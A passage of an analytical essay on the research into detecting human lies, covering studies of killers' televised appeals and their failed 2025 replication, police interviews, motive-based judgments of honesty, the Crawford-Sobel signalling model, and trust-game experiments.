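| Average number of words | 48 | 22 |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 5% of words | 14% of words |

A formula that combined the four cues correctly classified 24 of the genuine speakers and 23 of the killers, or 90% of the total.

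Ten Brinke and Porter think killers use tentative words to avoid committing themselves to the lie. One of their examples is Michael White, a Canadian who had killed his pregnant wife. He told her on television that if she saw him, she should "just stay there, we'll find you", and later led a search party to her body. But an innocent husband who doesn't know whether his wife is alive also has good reason to say "if". The percentages also exaggerate the difference. Multiplying them by the average length of the appeals gives roughly three tentative words for each killer and two or three for each genuine speaker, so the killers mainly used fewer other words.

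The facial cues may not be leakage either. Grieving people tend to raise only the inner ends of their eyebrows, which is hard to do on purpose. Ten Brinke and Porter think the killers tried to look sad, but raised their whole brows and looked surprised instead. If so, the surprised look came from bad acting and need not have revealed a hidden emotion. The only full-face microexpressions were flashes of sadness from two genuine speakers.

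*Darwin the Detective*, a companion study by ten Brinke, Porter and Baker, recorded the movements of individual facial muscles in 52 direct appeals. In the first study, the researchers had interpreted the killers' smiles as leaked happiness, perhaps satisfaction at the victim's death, or as nervous laughter. In the companion study, the smiles usually did not involve the muscles around the eyes, and the researchers concluded that the killers were smiling to hide another emotion. So a smile counts as support for the theory whether it reveals a feeling or hides one.

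The table shows how well three of the muscle movements separated the two groups. The last row shows what would happen if a judge ignored the face and assumed that anyone whose missing relative was a spouse or partner was a killer. That row uses the counts ten Brinke and Porter give for the 52 direct appeals they studied.

| Feature | Genuine (of 26) | Deceptive (of 26) | Correctly classified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
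| Pulled down the corners of the mouth | 22 | 13 | 67% |
| Raised the whole brow | 4 | 14 | 69% |
| Smiled without the eye muscles | 5 | 15 | 69% |
| Was appealing for a spouse or partner | 0 | 14 | 77% |

### Why 90% was too high

The last row shows a serious problem with the appeals research. The killers were most often the victim's husband or boyfriend, while the genuine speakers were most often parents of a missing child. A parent may speak for longer and look sadder than an innocent husband would, so some of the supposed cues to lying could be differences between parents and partners. Only one of the 43 genuine speakers in the full sample was appealing for a partner, so the data cannot show how innocent partners behave. The researchers could have partly avoided this by comparing only speakers who were appealing for a child or parent.

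The other problem is that they built and tested the formula on the same 52 people. Of the 17 cues common enough to analyze, they put the four significant ones into the formula. Even if all 17 cues were independent and had nothing to do with guilt, picking the best four and weighting them to fit 52 people would classify roughly 70% of them correctly. The estimates were also very unstable. An expression of surprise multiplied the odds of guilt by about 12, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to more than 100 million.

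Ten Brinke and Porter acknowledged that the formula needed testing on other and larger samples, but they thought that training legal and security staff to spot cues like these would probably improve decisions. They cited a one-day workshop in which psychologists' accuracy rose from 46% to 81%. The workshop taught the psychologists the findings from these appeals and then tested them on videos of the same people. The result is good evidence that psychologists can learn which features these particular killers had, but little evidence of how well they would judge a stranger's televised appeal.

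The way cases enter the sample probably makes lying look easier to detect as well. Researchers can include only killers whom the police have caught, and a man whose appeal persuades everyone may never become a suspect. Jurors may also have seen the appeal and thought the defendant looked insincere, so his behavior could have contributed to the verdict that researchers later used as proof of his guilt. Requiring strong evidence makes this less likely, but it doesn't correct for the killers who were never caught.

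### Different cues in another set of appeals

Wright Whelan and colleagues studied 32 appeals, half of them deceptive, and found a partly different set of cues. Killers looked away and shook their heads more, and used vague phrases such as "kind of" and "possibly" more often. Honest speakers more often said that they hoped to find the person alive, spoke lovingly of the person, or appealed to how people normally feel or behave, as in "how could anybody do this". A simple count of these cues classified 78% of the speakers correctly, misclassified 13% and left the rest undecided.

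These researchers also tested the cues on the same speakers they had used to choose them, and said that the analysis could not show whether the cues would work for other speakers. Two of the 32 classifications depended on cases still awaiting trial. The researcher who counted the cues in all the videos may have known which speakers were guilty, since only the second coder, who checked a quarter of them, is described as blind. But the two coders agreed closely, which makes serious bias less likely.

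Eight of the honest speakers read from a prepared statement, and only one of the killers did. Someone reading aloud is less likely to say "kind of" or leave a sentence unfinished, so the vague language could indicate that a speaker had no script. The researchers reasonably left readers out of their analysis of gaze, because looking down at a page has nothing to do with lying. This left only about 20 people for gaze aversion, the most accurate cue, which classified 79% of them correctly. In ten Brinke and Porter's sample, killers also looked away more (28% of the time against 14%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

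Vague or tentative language distinguished killers in both studies. This is the best candidate for a cue that holds across appeals, although the studies used news footage from some of the same countries and may share some cases.

A second paper by Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft, *Subjective cues to deception/honesty in a high stakes situation* (2014), relied on general impressions. The researchers asked two people who had scored above 87% on an earlier test with appeals to explain their judgments of nine videos. They drew 50 possible cues from the explanations, such as "fake emotion", "creepy" and a lack of sympathy for the speaker. Panels of five observers then rated the videos on these cues, and some of the ratings differed between honest speakers and killers.

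The researchers warn that such ratings may reflect what offenders are like rather than the act of lying. A cold and unlikable man may seem that way even when he is telling the truth. To separate the two, researchers would need videos of the same man making true statements, which news reports of an appeal seldom provide.

Cues from appeals may not apply to other serious lies. In earlier work, Wright Whelan found that people making false appeals had higher voices, hesitated more and looked away more than people making honest ones. She found none of these differences between people who made false confessions and people who made true ones. In a 2009 study of emergency calls about killings, Harpster and colleagues found 19 behaviors that distinguished callers who were involved from innocent ones. Some, such as insulting the victim or accepting that the victim was dead, make sense only in that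 kind of call.

### The 2025 replication

Ten Brinke and a different team tested whether the 2012 cues worked on new cases. *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues, 2025) was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers knew the results. This prevents researchers from choosing their cues after seeing which ones worked.

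Some of the cues appeared again in the new appeals and others did not, but together they identified the killers no better than chance, according to UBC Magazine. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the result as mixed in its entry on the original study, *Cry me a river*. That is fair to the individual cues, but for anyone who wanted to use the 90% formula to solve crimes, the result is a failure.

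A cue can hold up in new cases even when a formula based on it fails. Suppose that killers again say fewer words than honest relatives, but television stations now broadcast shorter clips of everyone. A formula trained to treat 22 words as suspicious and 48 as normal would classify most of the honest relatives as liars. The groups would still differ, but nobody could use the difference without knowing how long a normal appeal is.

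Ten Brinke similarly says investigators shouldn't assume that signals from one group apply to everyone, especially in police interviews, and suggests that a more personalized approach may be necessary.

*Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* cites work by Su and Levine in which a program used facial movements to detect high-stakes lies much more accurately than people usually do. The useful movements included raised brows, smiles, lowered lip corners and blinks, nearly the same ones that ten Brinke's group studied. The 2012 formula had also looked impressive on one collection of videos, so the program also needs testing on another collection.

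### Police interviews

Recorded police interviews avoid one weakness of the appeals, because researchers can often compare how the same suspect behaves when lying and when telling the truth. But these studies have seldom included many suspects. Wright Whelan and colleagues point out that a series of papers by Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and others uses the same 16 suspects, and that one study by Vrij and Mann examined a single person.

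Mann and Vrij (2006) found that suspects in police interviews seemed more tense when telling the truth than when lying, which gives little support to the popular image of the nervous liar. Koper and Sahlman (1991) had found the opposite in other real-life lies by highly motivated people. One possible explanation for the police result is that the truthful parts of an interview include admissions, which may be more stressful to make than a denial the suspect has already repeated several times.

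The results for blinking also conflict. Suspects in the police interviews blinked less when they lied, while the killers in the appeals ten Brinke and Porter studied blinked somewhat more than genuine speakers, though the difference was not significant. Ten Brinke and Porter propose that people blink more when they cover one emotion with another and less when they try to show no emotion. This could be right, but a detective would have to know which of these a suspect was attempting before interpreting the blinks.

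Several studies of serious lies, including one of criminal interrogations by Davis and colleagues, have found that liars shake their heads more. This may simply be because lies in an interrogation are often denials, and people shake their heads when they say no. An innocent suspect who denies everything might shake his head just as often, so the fair comparison would be between true and false denials.

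Experienced criminals may also behave differently from students. In laboratory studies, liars tend to make fewer hand and arm movements. Ten Brinke and Porter cite research suggesting that criminals do not follow this pattern and may even gesture more to distract the listener. Two studies of police interviews found no difference in these movements between lies and truths, so looking for unusually still hands would not have helped officers detect the lies in those interviews.

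The results are also poor for people who judge serious lies by eye. Ten Brinke and Porter cite research by Vrij and Mann, who also used cases of this kind, as evidence that even police officers do about as well as chance. Bond and DePaulo included studies of murderers' lies and criminal interrogations in their collection, and conclude that accuracy for high-stakes lies is within a few points of 50%. They do not report police interviews separately, so accuracy there could be higher than their average.

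## Judging honesty by the apparent motive to deceive

People who judge a stranger's honesty from his face and voice do little better than chance, even when the lie is serious. Outside the laboratory, though, they usually know something about the speaker's situation and can consider what he would gain by lying. A buyer discounts a seller's praise of a used car without looking for signs of nervousness, but believes him if he volunteers that the brakes are worn, because that admission could hurt the sale.

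Levine writes in *When to believe lies* that people are typically honest unless they have a specific reason to deceive. In his truth-default theory, a listener can stop presuming honesty because of, among other things, a **motive to deceive**, a visible reason why the speaker would gain from having a false statement believed. Levine calls this part of the theory the **projected motive model**. As Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, summarize it, people know that others may lie if they have a good reason, so they may doubt a speaker who seems to have one.

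The psychologist Chris Street explains the same judgments a little differently. In his adaptive lie detector account, people prefer evidence about the particular statement, such as a photograph of a man at the Eiffel Tower when he claims he has never been to France. Without such evidence, they make an informed guess from what they know about people in general. A motive to lie could inform that guess, whereas in Levine's theory it interrupts a habit of believing.

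### Lying when the truth won't do

Judging people's honesty by their motives makes sense only if motives affect how often people lie. Serota and colleagues (2010) describe the philosopher Sissela Bok's principle of veracity, which holds that a lie needs a justification and a true statement does not. Levine, Kim and Hamel (2010) tested whether people behave this way in three experiments. In the first two, each with 66 participants, people read about situations in which an honest answer either would or would not serve the speaker's purpose, then chose or wrote what they would say. In the third, 126 people had a chance to cheat for money, and an interrogator then asked whether they had cheated.

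When the truth served their purpose, people answered honestly 98.5% to 100% of the time. When the truth was a problem, they lied 60.0% to 64.3% of the time, so more than a third still told the truth.

The 60% figures probably don't apply to everyone with a motive. In the first two experiments, people only reported what they would say. In the third, the people with something to hide had already chosen to cheat. They may lie more readily than someone who has a motive through bad luck, such as an employee who was standing next to the printer when a colleague broke it.

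### Confessions and denials

The projected motive model predicts that people will believe confessions and doubt denials, because a confession usually harms the speaker and a denial usually helps. Levine, Kim and Blair tested this in 2010 with true and false examples of both. Judges tended to believe the confessions, true or false, and were more doubtful about the denials.

Believing confessions is usually sensible. A reanalysis of cheating experiments with 485 participants found that true confessions were common and false ones uncommon. Doubting denials is harder to defend. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 suspects, 300 are guilty, and 80% of the guilty and 99% of the innocent deny it. Of the 933 denials, 693 would be true.

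| | Guilty | Innocent | Share who are guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confess | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| Deny | 240 | 693 | 26% |

A confession raises the chance of guilt from 30% to 90%, while a denial lowers it slightly, to 26%. An interrogator who treats the denial as a sign of guilt, because a guilty man would gain by it, forgets that an innocent man would gain by it too. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, make the same point about a defendant on trial for murder, who has a strong motive to deny the killing whether or not he did it. His incentives therefore become fully clear only to someone who has learned the truth in another way.

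Trusting confessions also misleads people when the speaker has a hidden motive to lie. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) had college students and police investigators judge true and false confessions by prison inmates. The police were more confident than the students but generally less accurate, and more inclined to think the inmates guilty. The inmates who confessed falsely did so at the researchers' request, which the judges couldn't tell from the recordings. A real suspect might confess falsely to end an interrogation or protect a son, and the jury might not learn of either motive.

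### Judges who know the sender's incentive

Bond's team wanted to know how well people could detect lies if they knew exactly what the speaker stood to gain. They recorded 32 students, each describing a favorite or least favorite high school course. Before each description, another student explained that the speaker could claim either to like the course or to dislike it. One claim would let the speaker leave at once with full credit, and the other would mean watching a clock for another 15 minutes. The speakers had already watched it for 15 minutes and knew how dull it was. The claim that let them leave was a lie for half of them and the truth for the other half, and all 32 made it.

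In three experiments, the researchers then showed different parts of the recordings to new groups of students, 244 in all, who judged whether each speaker had lied.

| What judges saw | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| **First experiment** | |
| Instructions, then the description with sound | 99% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Description with sound | 58% |
| Instructions only | 97% |
| **Third experiment** | |
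| Description without sound | 51% |
| Instructions only | 97% |
| Instructions, then the description without sound | 76% |

The judges who were 97% accurate never saw the speakers. They heard what each speaker would gain by lying or telling the truth and guessed which the speaker would do. By comparison, the best group in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 collection averaged 73%.

The 99% from the first experiment is less impressive because the instructions appear to have mentioned whether the course was the speaker's favorite or least favorite. A judge who knew that a course was the speaker's favorite and heard the speaker complain about it could recognize the lie without thinking about incentives.

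The incentive was also unusually effective. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that few real incentives would sway everyone and that weaker ones would reveal less. It was strange, too, because it rewarded half of the speakers for lying and the other half for telling the truth, and the judges knew which reward each speaker had been offered. A real motive, like the murder defendant's, more often rewards a particular claim, and the listener doesn't know whether that claim is true.

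The last row of the table may be more relevant to ordinary life. Judges who heard the instructions and then watched the speaker in silence did much worse than judges who heard the instructions alone. They accused 29% of the speakers with a reason to tell the truth of lying, and believed 18% of those with a reason to lie. Their accuracy was close to the average of 51% and 97%, as if they had gone by the instructions half the time and by the speaker's manner the other half.

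Bond and colleagues think people find the idea of nonverbal signs of lying so attractive that they let it override better information. They considered another explanation, the dilution effect, in which people make less extreme predictions when they receive useless information along with useful information. They rejected it partly because watching the speaker did not make judges less accurate in the first experiment. But judges in that experiment could hear the speaker's claim, which was very useful, so dilution remains a possible explanation.

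People also neglect other kinds of background information. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul and others in which judges learned that at most a third of the events they would see were deceptive. The judges would have been right at least 67% of the time if they had called every event truthful. Instead, they tried to pick out the lies and were right less than 60% of the time.

### How much a motive should change a judgment

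Suppose that people lie in 5% of their statements when they have no motive and in 40% when they have one. These rates are invented, though the gap is smaller than the one Levine, Kim and Hamel found. The odds that a statement is a lie are then 5 to 95 without a motive and 40 to 60 with one. Dividing the second by the first gives

(0.40 / 0.60) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 12.7.

By comparison, a verdict of "liar" from a typical laboratory judge multiplies the odds that the speaker is lying by only about 1.23. The table shows the effect of this verdict.

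| | Chance of a lie before the verdict | After "liar" | After "honest" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker has no motive | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Speaker has a motive | 40% | 45% | 36% |

It would take about 12 verdicts of "liar" from judges who make independent mistakes to move the odds as far as the motive does. Their mistakes wouldn't be independent if all 12 had watched the same shifty-looking man. The comparison doesn't depend much on the invented rates, because a motive would be as weak a clue as one verdict only if it raised the rate of lying from 5% to about 6%.

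The factor of 12.7 applies to a listener who thought the speaker had no motive to lie and then discovers one. Most listeners start out unsure. If one speaker in five has a motive, 12% of statements are lies, and learning that a particular speaker has a motive raises the chance that his statement is a lie from 12% to 40%. That multiplies the odds by about 4.9, still far more than a judge's opinion of the speaker's manner does.

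Even so, a motive to deceive is a bad reason to call someone a liar. As an example, one could apply three simple rules to 1,000 statements, 200 of them from speakers with such a motive.

| Rule | Lies caught (of 120) | Honest statements doubted (of 880) | Statements classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believe everyone | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Doubt everyone who has a motive | 80 | 120 | 84% |
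| Doubt everyone whose manner seems dishonest | 57 | 340 | 60% |

Following the second rule catches two thirds of the lies, but 60% of the people accused are honest, and it leads to more mistakes overall than believing everybody. It also misses the 40 lies told by people who seem to have no motive. In practice it would miss more, since people who gain by lying often hide their motive. For example, a patient may not know that a drug company pays the doctor who recommends its pills.

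Bond and colleagues advise practitioners to give a suspect's incentives heavy weight and pay less attention to behavior. Paying less attention to behavior is sound advice, but giving incentives heavy weight could do harm in a police station, where every suspect has a motive to deny the crime. A motive is more useful for deciding which statements to check, because checking 200 statements to find 80 lies is a reasonable use of an auditor's time, and an honest person loses little by being checked.

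### Checking the facts

People detect lies much better when they can compare a statement with background information than when they only observe the sender. Blair, Levine and Shaw reported eight experiments on this in 2010. In some, the judges knew what people normally do in the situation, and in others they had read a preliminary report on the crime that a suspect was denying. Judges with such information were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for judges who had only the sender's behavior.

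In the first study, telling the judges what was normal made no difference. According to Bond and colleagues, accuracy improved only after the researchers motivated the judges to do well and pointed out which facts mattered and why. A police officer with a thick case file may also need help using it, particularly if he is watching the suspect's hands.

Most people who catch a lie in everyday life also do it through facts. In Hee Sun Park and colleagues' 2002 study of how students had discovered real lies, only about 2% said they had relied only on the liar's words or manner at the time. Masip and Sánchez later combined four studies of this kind and found that 82% of the clues people mentioned were unrelated to the liar's behavior.

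Memory alone could produce this pattern if people remember the letter or text message that settled the question and forget the odd tone of voice that made them look for it. Another team tested this by asking 158 students either how they had discovered a lie or how they had come to suspect one. Only one of the 75 students in the first group mentioned the liar's behavior, compared with 36 of the 83 in the second. So people do seem to become suspicious because of someone's manner, even if they need better evidence to find out whether they were right. The answers don't show how many of the suspicions were wrong.

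Sánchez and colleagues avoided some of the memory problem by having 25 Spanish students fill in a survey over ten weeks whenever they thought they had caught a lie. The students reported 67 lies. They discovered 41 of these without suspecting anything beforehand, and 83% of the clues in those cases were facts, such as physical evidence or a contradiction with something they knew. None of these clues seems to have been a motive.

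The students suspected the other 26 lies first and then tried to confirm them. About a third of their methods involved watching or listening for signs of lying, but 14 of the 19 methods they rated most useful involved looking for facts. The sample is tiny, and nobody verified that the 67 statements were lies, although the students were very sure of most of them. The survey also couldn't include lies that the students believed.

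### People who could gain by lying and don't

Economists have long assumed that people will misreport what they know whenever they gain from it. If that were true, a listener who knew the speaker's incentives could predict every lie. Uri Gneezy (2005) tested the assumption with a game for two strangers. The first player knew how much money each of two options would pay each player. The second knew nothing about the payments and had to choose an option after the first sent a message saying which one would pay the second more. The first player could earn more by lying, at the second's expense.

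| Liar's gain | Other player's loss | Players who lied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

Whether the first player lied depended on both his own gain and the harm to the other player. Nearly half told the truth even when lying could earn them $10. So a listener guessing whether someone will lie to her should consider how much the lie would harm her and whether the speaker would mind. The figures may slightly understate dishonesty, since a player who expected to be disbelieved could deceive by telling the truth.

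Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) found the same reluctance on a much larger scale in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, which combines 90 experiments. In a typical experiment, people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody can check an individual report, but the researchers know what average to expect if everyone is honest. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

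If the die paid $1 a point, honest players would average $3.50 and players who always claimed a six would get $6. If players gave up three quarters of the $2.50 they could gain by lying, they would average about $4.10. That average could come from a quarter of the players always claiming a six and the rest never lying, or from everyone exaggerating a little. Which of these is true matters to someone dealing with one particular person. Levine argues that a few prolific liars tell most lies. A small motive may be enough for them.

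These experiments involve small sums, and the participants usually aren't in trouble. A person who reports her die roll honestly when a lie would earn her $2 might still lie to keep her job. But lies in the experiments are anonymous and carry no punishment, while most real liars have to worry about getting caught.

### Advice from someone with partly different interests

Many speakers share only some of their listener's goals. A contractor wants a homeowner to have a sound roof, but also wants to sell her slightly more work than it needs. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can believe in such cases if the speaker can lie without penalty, and the listener can't check what he says but knows what he wants.

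Suppose the contractor has inspected the roof, and every level of damage from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The homeowner wants to replace exactly the damaged share, but the contractor wants her to replace 10 percentage points more. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the share they want replaced and the share she replaces.

She can't rely on an exact figure from him. If she did, he would add 10 points to it. If she then subtracted 10 points, he would add 20, and so on until the figures meant nothing. But she can believe a vaguer report. Suppose "minor" means that less than 30% of the roof is damaged and "major" means more. She then replaces the middle of the range he reports, which is 15% for "minor" and 65% for "major".

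The contractor now has no reason to lie. If he finds 20% damage, he wants her to replace 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so he says "minor". If he finds 40%, he wants her to replace 50%, which is closer to 65%, so he says "major". At exactly 30% damage he wants her to replace 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%.

More generally, let b be the extra share he wants and x the boundary between the two reports. At the boundary, what he wants must lie halfway between her two responses:

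x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b.

When b reaches a quarter of the roof, x falls to zero and there is no "minor" report left to believe. When b is small, the contractor can use more than two reports, and the table gives the most detailed set that she can believe.

| Extra share the contractor wants | Reports the homeowner can believe |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The exact figure |
| 5 points | 0–13%, 13–47% or 47–100% |
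| 10 points | 0–30% or 30–100% |
| 25 points or more | None |

A speaker with a motive to exaggerate can still be a useful source, but the motive limits how precise he can be and still be believable, especially when his claims favor him. With a bias of 5 points, a report of light damage narrows the truth to a range of 13 points, while a report of heavy damage narrows it only to a range of 53. The used-car buyer follows roughly this logic when he believes the seller about the worn brakes and ignores the praise.

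Real contractors probably reveal more than the model predicts, since Gneezy's and Abeler's results suggest that many people dislike lying even when it carries no penalty. The model depends more heavily on the assumption that the homeowner knows the contractor's bias. If she thinks their interests are identical, she will believe his exact figure, and he can add his 10 points every time.

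## What trust between people rests on

The homeowner with the damaged roof can believe part of what her contractor tells her because she knows what he wants. She doesn't have to study his face. If most trust worked like this, people could get along well despite being bad at detecting lies. Someone who holds this view might argue as follows:

1. If people usually trusted the right person because they could read involuntary signals, they would have to read those signals well.
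2. They read them badly.
3. They usually trust the right person anyway.
4. So something else makes their trust well placed, probably that people have similar needs and moral feelings.

The first half of step 4 follows from the other steps, but the second half is only a suggestion. If nobody has ever burgled a house with a broken lock, something other than the lock must be the reason, which could be the dog, the neighbors or the lack of anything to steal.

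Step 2 relies on experiments with strangers, and "badly" there means slightly better than guessing. Step 3 may be false when the other person has a lot to gain by cheating, even though it sounds like common sense.

### Feeling sure and being right

People who trust the right person may be wrong about why they succeeded. Suppose 95% of the applicants for a babysitting job are reliable, and a mother interviews them and hires the first one who strikes her as honest. If she accepts 61% of the reliable applicants and 53% of the unreliable ones, the rates at which laboratory judges believe truths and lies, about 95.6% of the sitters she accepts will be reliable. Hiring the first applicant without an interview would have given her a 95% chance of a reliable sitter.

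A parent choosing a babysitter will be pleased with her choice about 19 times in 20. She may well credit her instinct, but she succeeds almost entirely because most babysitters are honest. Her account of how she chose is good evidence of what made her feel safe, but it doesn't show why the choice turned out well.

### Trusting someone with no face to read

People can trust someone they have never seen or heard. In the trust game described by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, investors passed money to anonymous trustees, and the experimenter tripled whatever they passed. Each pair played once and anonymously, which ruled out reputation, contracts and punishment as reasons to behave well.

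EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the experiment, gives results for 32 pairs. Thirty investors sent something, and the average was $5.16 out of $10. Of the 28 trustees who received more than the minimum, 12 gave back a dollar or nothing, and about four in ten gave back more than the investor had sent. Investors lost about 50 cents on average.

The researchers then showed these results to a second group before it played. The new investors sent about the same amount but gained $1.10 on average, because the trustees returned more. The increase in the amount returned is only weakly significant (p = .1), but it suggests that people behave better when they know others in their group have trusted one another.

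*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 repeats of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. Hiding players' choices from the experimenter as well made no significant difference, but investors sent less to a simulated partner than to a real one. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf, 2006) quotes a survey by the economist Colin Camerer, who concluded that the return to trust in these games is around zero.

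In a simpler version of the game, trust paid off. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two studies in which players could keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner, who would receive $20 and could return $10 or keep everything. Players also estimated how likely the partner was to return $10, and gave the lowest chance of winning at which they would gamble $5 to win $10.

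| | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average guess that the partner would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Average lowest chance for a gamble | 62% | 75% |
| Players who trusted | 64% | 56% |
| Partners who returned money | 79% | 90% |

At these rates of return, a player who trusted could expect $7.90 in the first study and $9.00 in the second, versus $5 for keeping the money. Partners may have behaved better than Berg's trustees because they had to choose between splitting the money evenly and returning nothing, so they couldn't return a token dollar.

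The players did not realize their trust was so well placed. Only 30% thought their partner was at least as reliable as the riskiest gamble they would accept, yet about twice as many handed over the money. When researchers asked why, the most common answer was "It's only $5", although these people would have refused to gamble the same $5 at better odds than they gave their partner.

Dunning and colleagues think the players felt obliged to trust, because keeping the money would insult the partner's character. They tested this by having some partners flip a coin to decide whether to return the money. The coin slightly improved the player's odds, but the share of players who handed over the money fell from 67% to 44%. Players also thought it less rude to keep their money when a coin would decide.

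Trust also depended on how the game looked. In two later studies, the researchers gave students a trust game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. Students trusted in 63% and 56% of the trust games but cooperated in only 31% and 36% of the dilemmas, and many were puzzled to learn that the games were nearly the same. The trust game reminded people of favors and gifts, while the dilemma reminded them of poker and chess.

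*Reciprocal Motives* points out that an investor could also be giving money out of kindness, without expecting any back. But kindness toward a stranger is unlikely to explain much of the trust in Dunning's experiments. When his group offered people a coin flip, they were no more willing to bet if a win would also pay a second person the same amount.

### Why people don't cheat

A sense of obligation can explain why players handed over their money, but not why most partners gave some back. Partners had nothing to gain, since the players would never know their names. The simplest explanation is that they thought returning money was fair, or would have felt bad about keeping everything. This supports the suggestion in step 4 that people have similar moral feelings. But Dunning's group found that partners returned money less often when the player's decision to trust was completely private, so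 some of this fairness may depend on who is watching.

People seem to judge other people's feelings by their own. *Trust from a Trait Perspective* (Thielmann, 2015) reports that people who score high on the personality trait Honesty-Humility are more trustworthy and expect others to be more trustworthy too. An honest person who judges others this way will be right about most people but will badly misjudge someone dishonest.

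Similar moral feelings are a much stronger reason to trust someone than similar needs. Two hungry people with one loaf have the same need, and that gives each a reason to be wary of the other. It helps if one person wants the other to do well.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin argued that I trust you when I think you have a reason to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. He called this **encapsulated interest**, because my interests become part of yours. A mechanic who hopes to service a driver's car for the next ten years has a reason to care whether its brakes work. Interests that coincide are not enough for trust. Two strangers at a bus stop both want the bus to come, but may not care whether the other gets a seat.

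Hardin's account fits trust in mechanics and friends better than it fits trust in anonymous games, where there is no relationship to continue. He could reply that Berg's investors were gambling rather than trusting, but he would still need another explanation for why some trustees sent money back.

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their goodwill. Kant's neighbors could rely on his regular habits as a clock, and they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them. In Baier's view, someone who trusts another person accepts that the other person could harm them, but does not expect the other person to want to.

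The coin experiment shows that people treat a person differently from a clock or a coin. But the players in the first study thought their partner was slightly more likely to cheat them than not. By Baier's definition, many of them didn't trust their partners, although they acted as if they did. Her account is mainly about what trust is, so results like these can't refute it. But it doesn't explain why so many partners had goodwill toward a stranger.

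Someone with no goodwill may still behave well to protect his reputation. Suppose that a paint supplier earns $50 from each honest order and could make $200 by taking a customer's money and sending nothing. After each honest order, there is a probability q that the customer will order again. If he is always honest, he can expect to earn

50 + 50q + 50q² + … = 50 / (1 − q).

This is more than $200 if q is above 0.75. He has a much better reason to be honest with a regular customer than with a tourist. Reviews and refunds strengthen that reason, because a customer he cheats can then drive away other customers or get her money back. A customer can often find all of this out without meeting him.

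### Believing by default

People also believe one another without considering any of these reasons. Levine calls the presumption of honesty highly adaptive because it makes communication efficient and most communication is honest, though it means people are occasionally deceived. According to Levine and Street, truth-default theory assumes that efficient communication is worth more than catching lies as people tell them. A traveler, for example, would lose a lot of time by checking every direction, price and train time.

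Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 59.9% said they had told none. Just 5.3% of the people told half of the lies, and one person reported 53. Without that 5.3%, the average would have been about 0.9.

This pattern benefits people who believe others by default, since most people they meet will tell them few lies. It also means that a single lie can reveal a lot about the person who told it. If someone discovered one of these lies at random, the chance that it came from one of the most frequent liars would be about 50%, compared with 5.3% for a person chosen at random. It would be right to become much more careful with that person, as long as people who lie a lot on one day also do so on others, which a one-day survey can't show.

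The survey relied on people to be honest about lying. Serota and colleagues argue that people are more likely to leave lies out than to invent them, but their average was higher than in most diary studies. Serota and Levine (2014) cite work by Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying. Levine notes in *A Few Prolific Liars* that another team replicated the finding and won an Ig Nobel Prize, a satirical science award, for doing so.

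The figures are consistent with most people lying occasionally. In an earlier diary study by DePaulo and others, about 95% of participants recorded at least one lie in a week. Someone who tells only a few lies about birthday presents may also still lie about $10,000.

Levine's theory explains well why people believe what they hear, and the survey helps to explain why they are usually right. But believing people doesn't make them honest, and the habit would do great harm in a town full of swindlers.

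### What meeting in person adds

People cooperate much more after they meet, which is odd if faces reveal so little. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analyzed 35 years of experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to predict what people did. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that communication greatly increased cooperation (d = 1.01). The effect was 1.21 for discussion in person and 0.46 for written messages. Someone who believes that involuntary signals reveal lies could argue that people cooperate after meeting because each can see that the other is honest.

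In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) looked for the cause by having pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma once. The table shows what the students could do before they chose.

| Contact before choosing | Cooperated |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21% |
| Saw each other in silence for 10 seconds | Slightly more than 21% |
| Talked for 2 minutes without promises | 43% |
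| Talked for 2 minutes about anything | 77% |

Seeing the other person's face for ten seconds made almost no difference. The largest increase, 34 percentage points, came from letting people make promises, which most of them kept.

He and colleagues attribute 74% of the total increase of 56 points to students recognizing who would cooperate, and 26%, or about 15 points, to students feeling bound by their own promises. Promises added 34 points, which leaves 19 that feeling bound does not explain. By their own estimate, then, much of the recognition came from hearing someone promise to cooperate rather than from involuntary signals. The published version, *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (2016), also treats commitment as important but not the largest factor.

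Students who talked without making promises still cooperated twice as often as those who had no contact. They could discuss what was fair, and they could also hear and watch each other for two minutes. The students could predict their partners' choices to some extent, so part of the increase in cooperation may come from reading people. The design can't separate the effects of seeing and hearing a partner.

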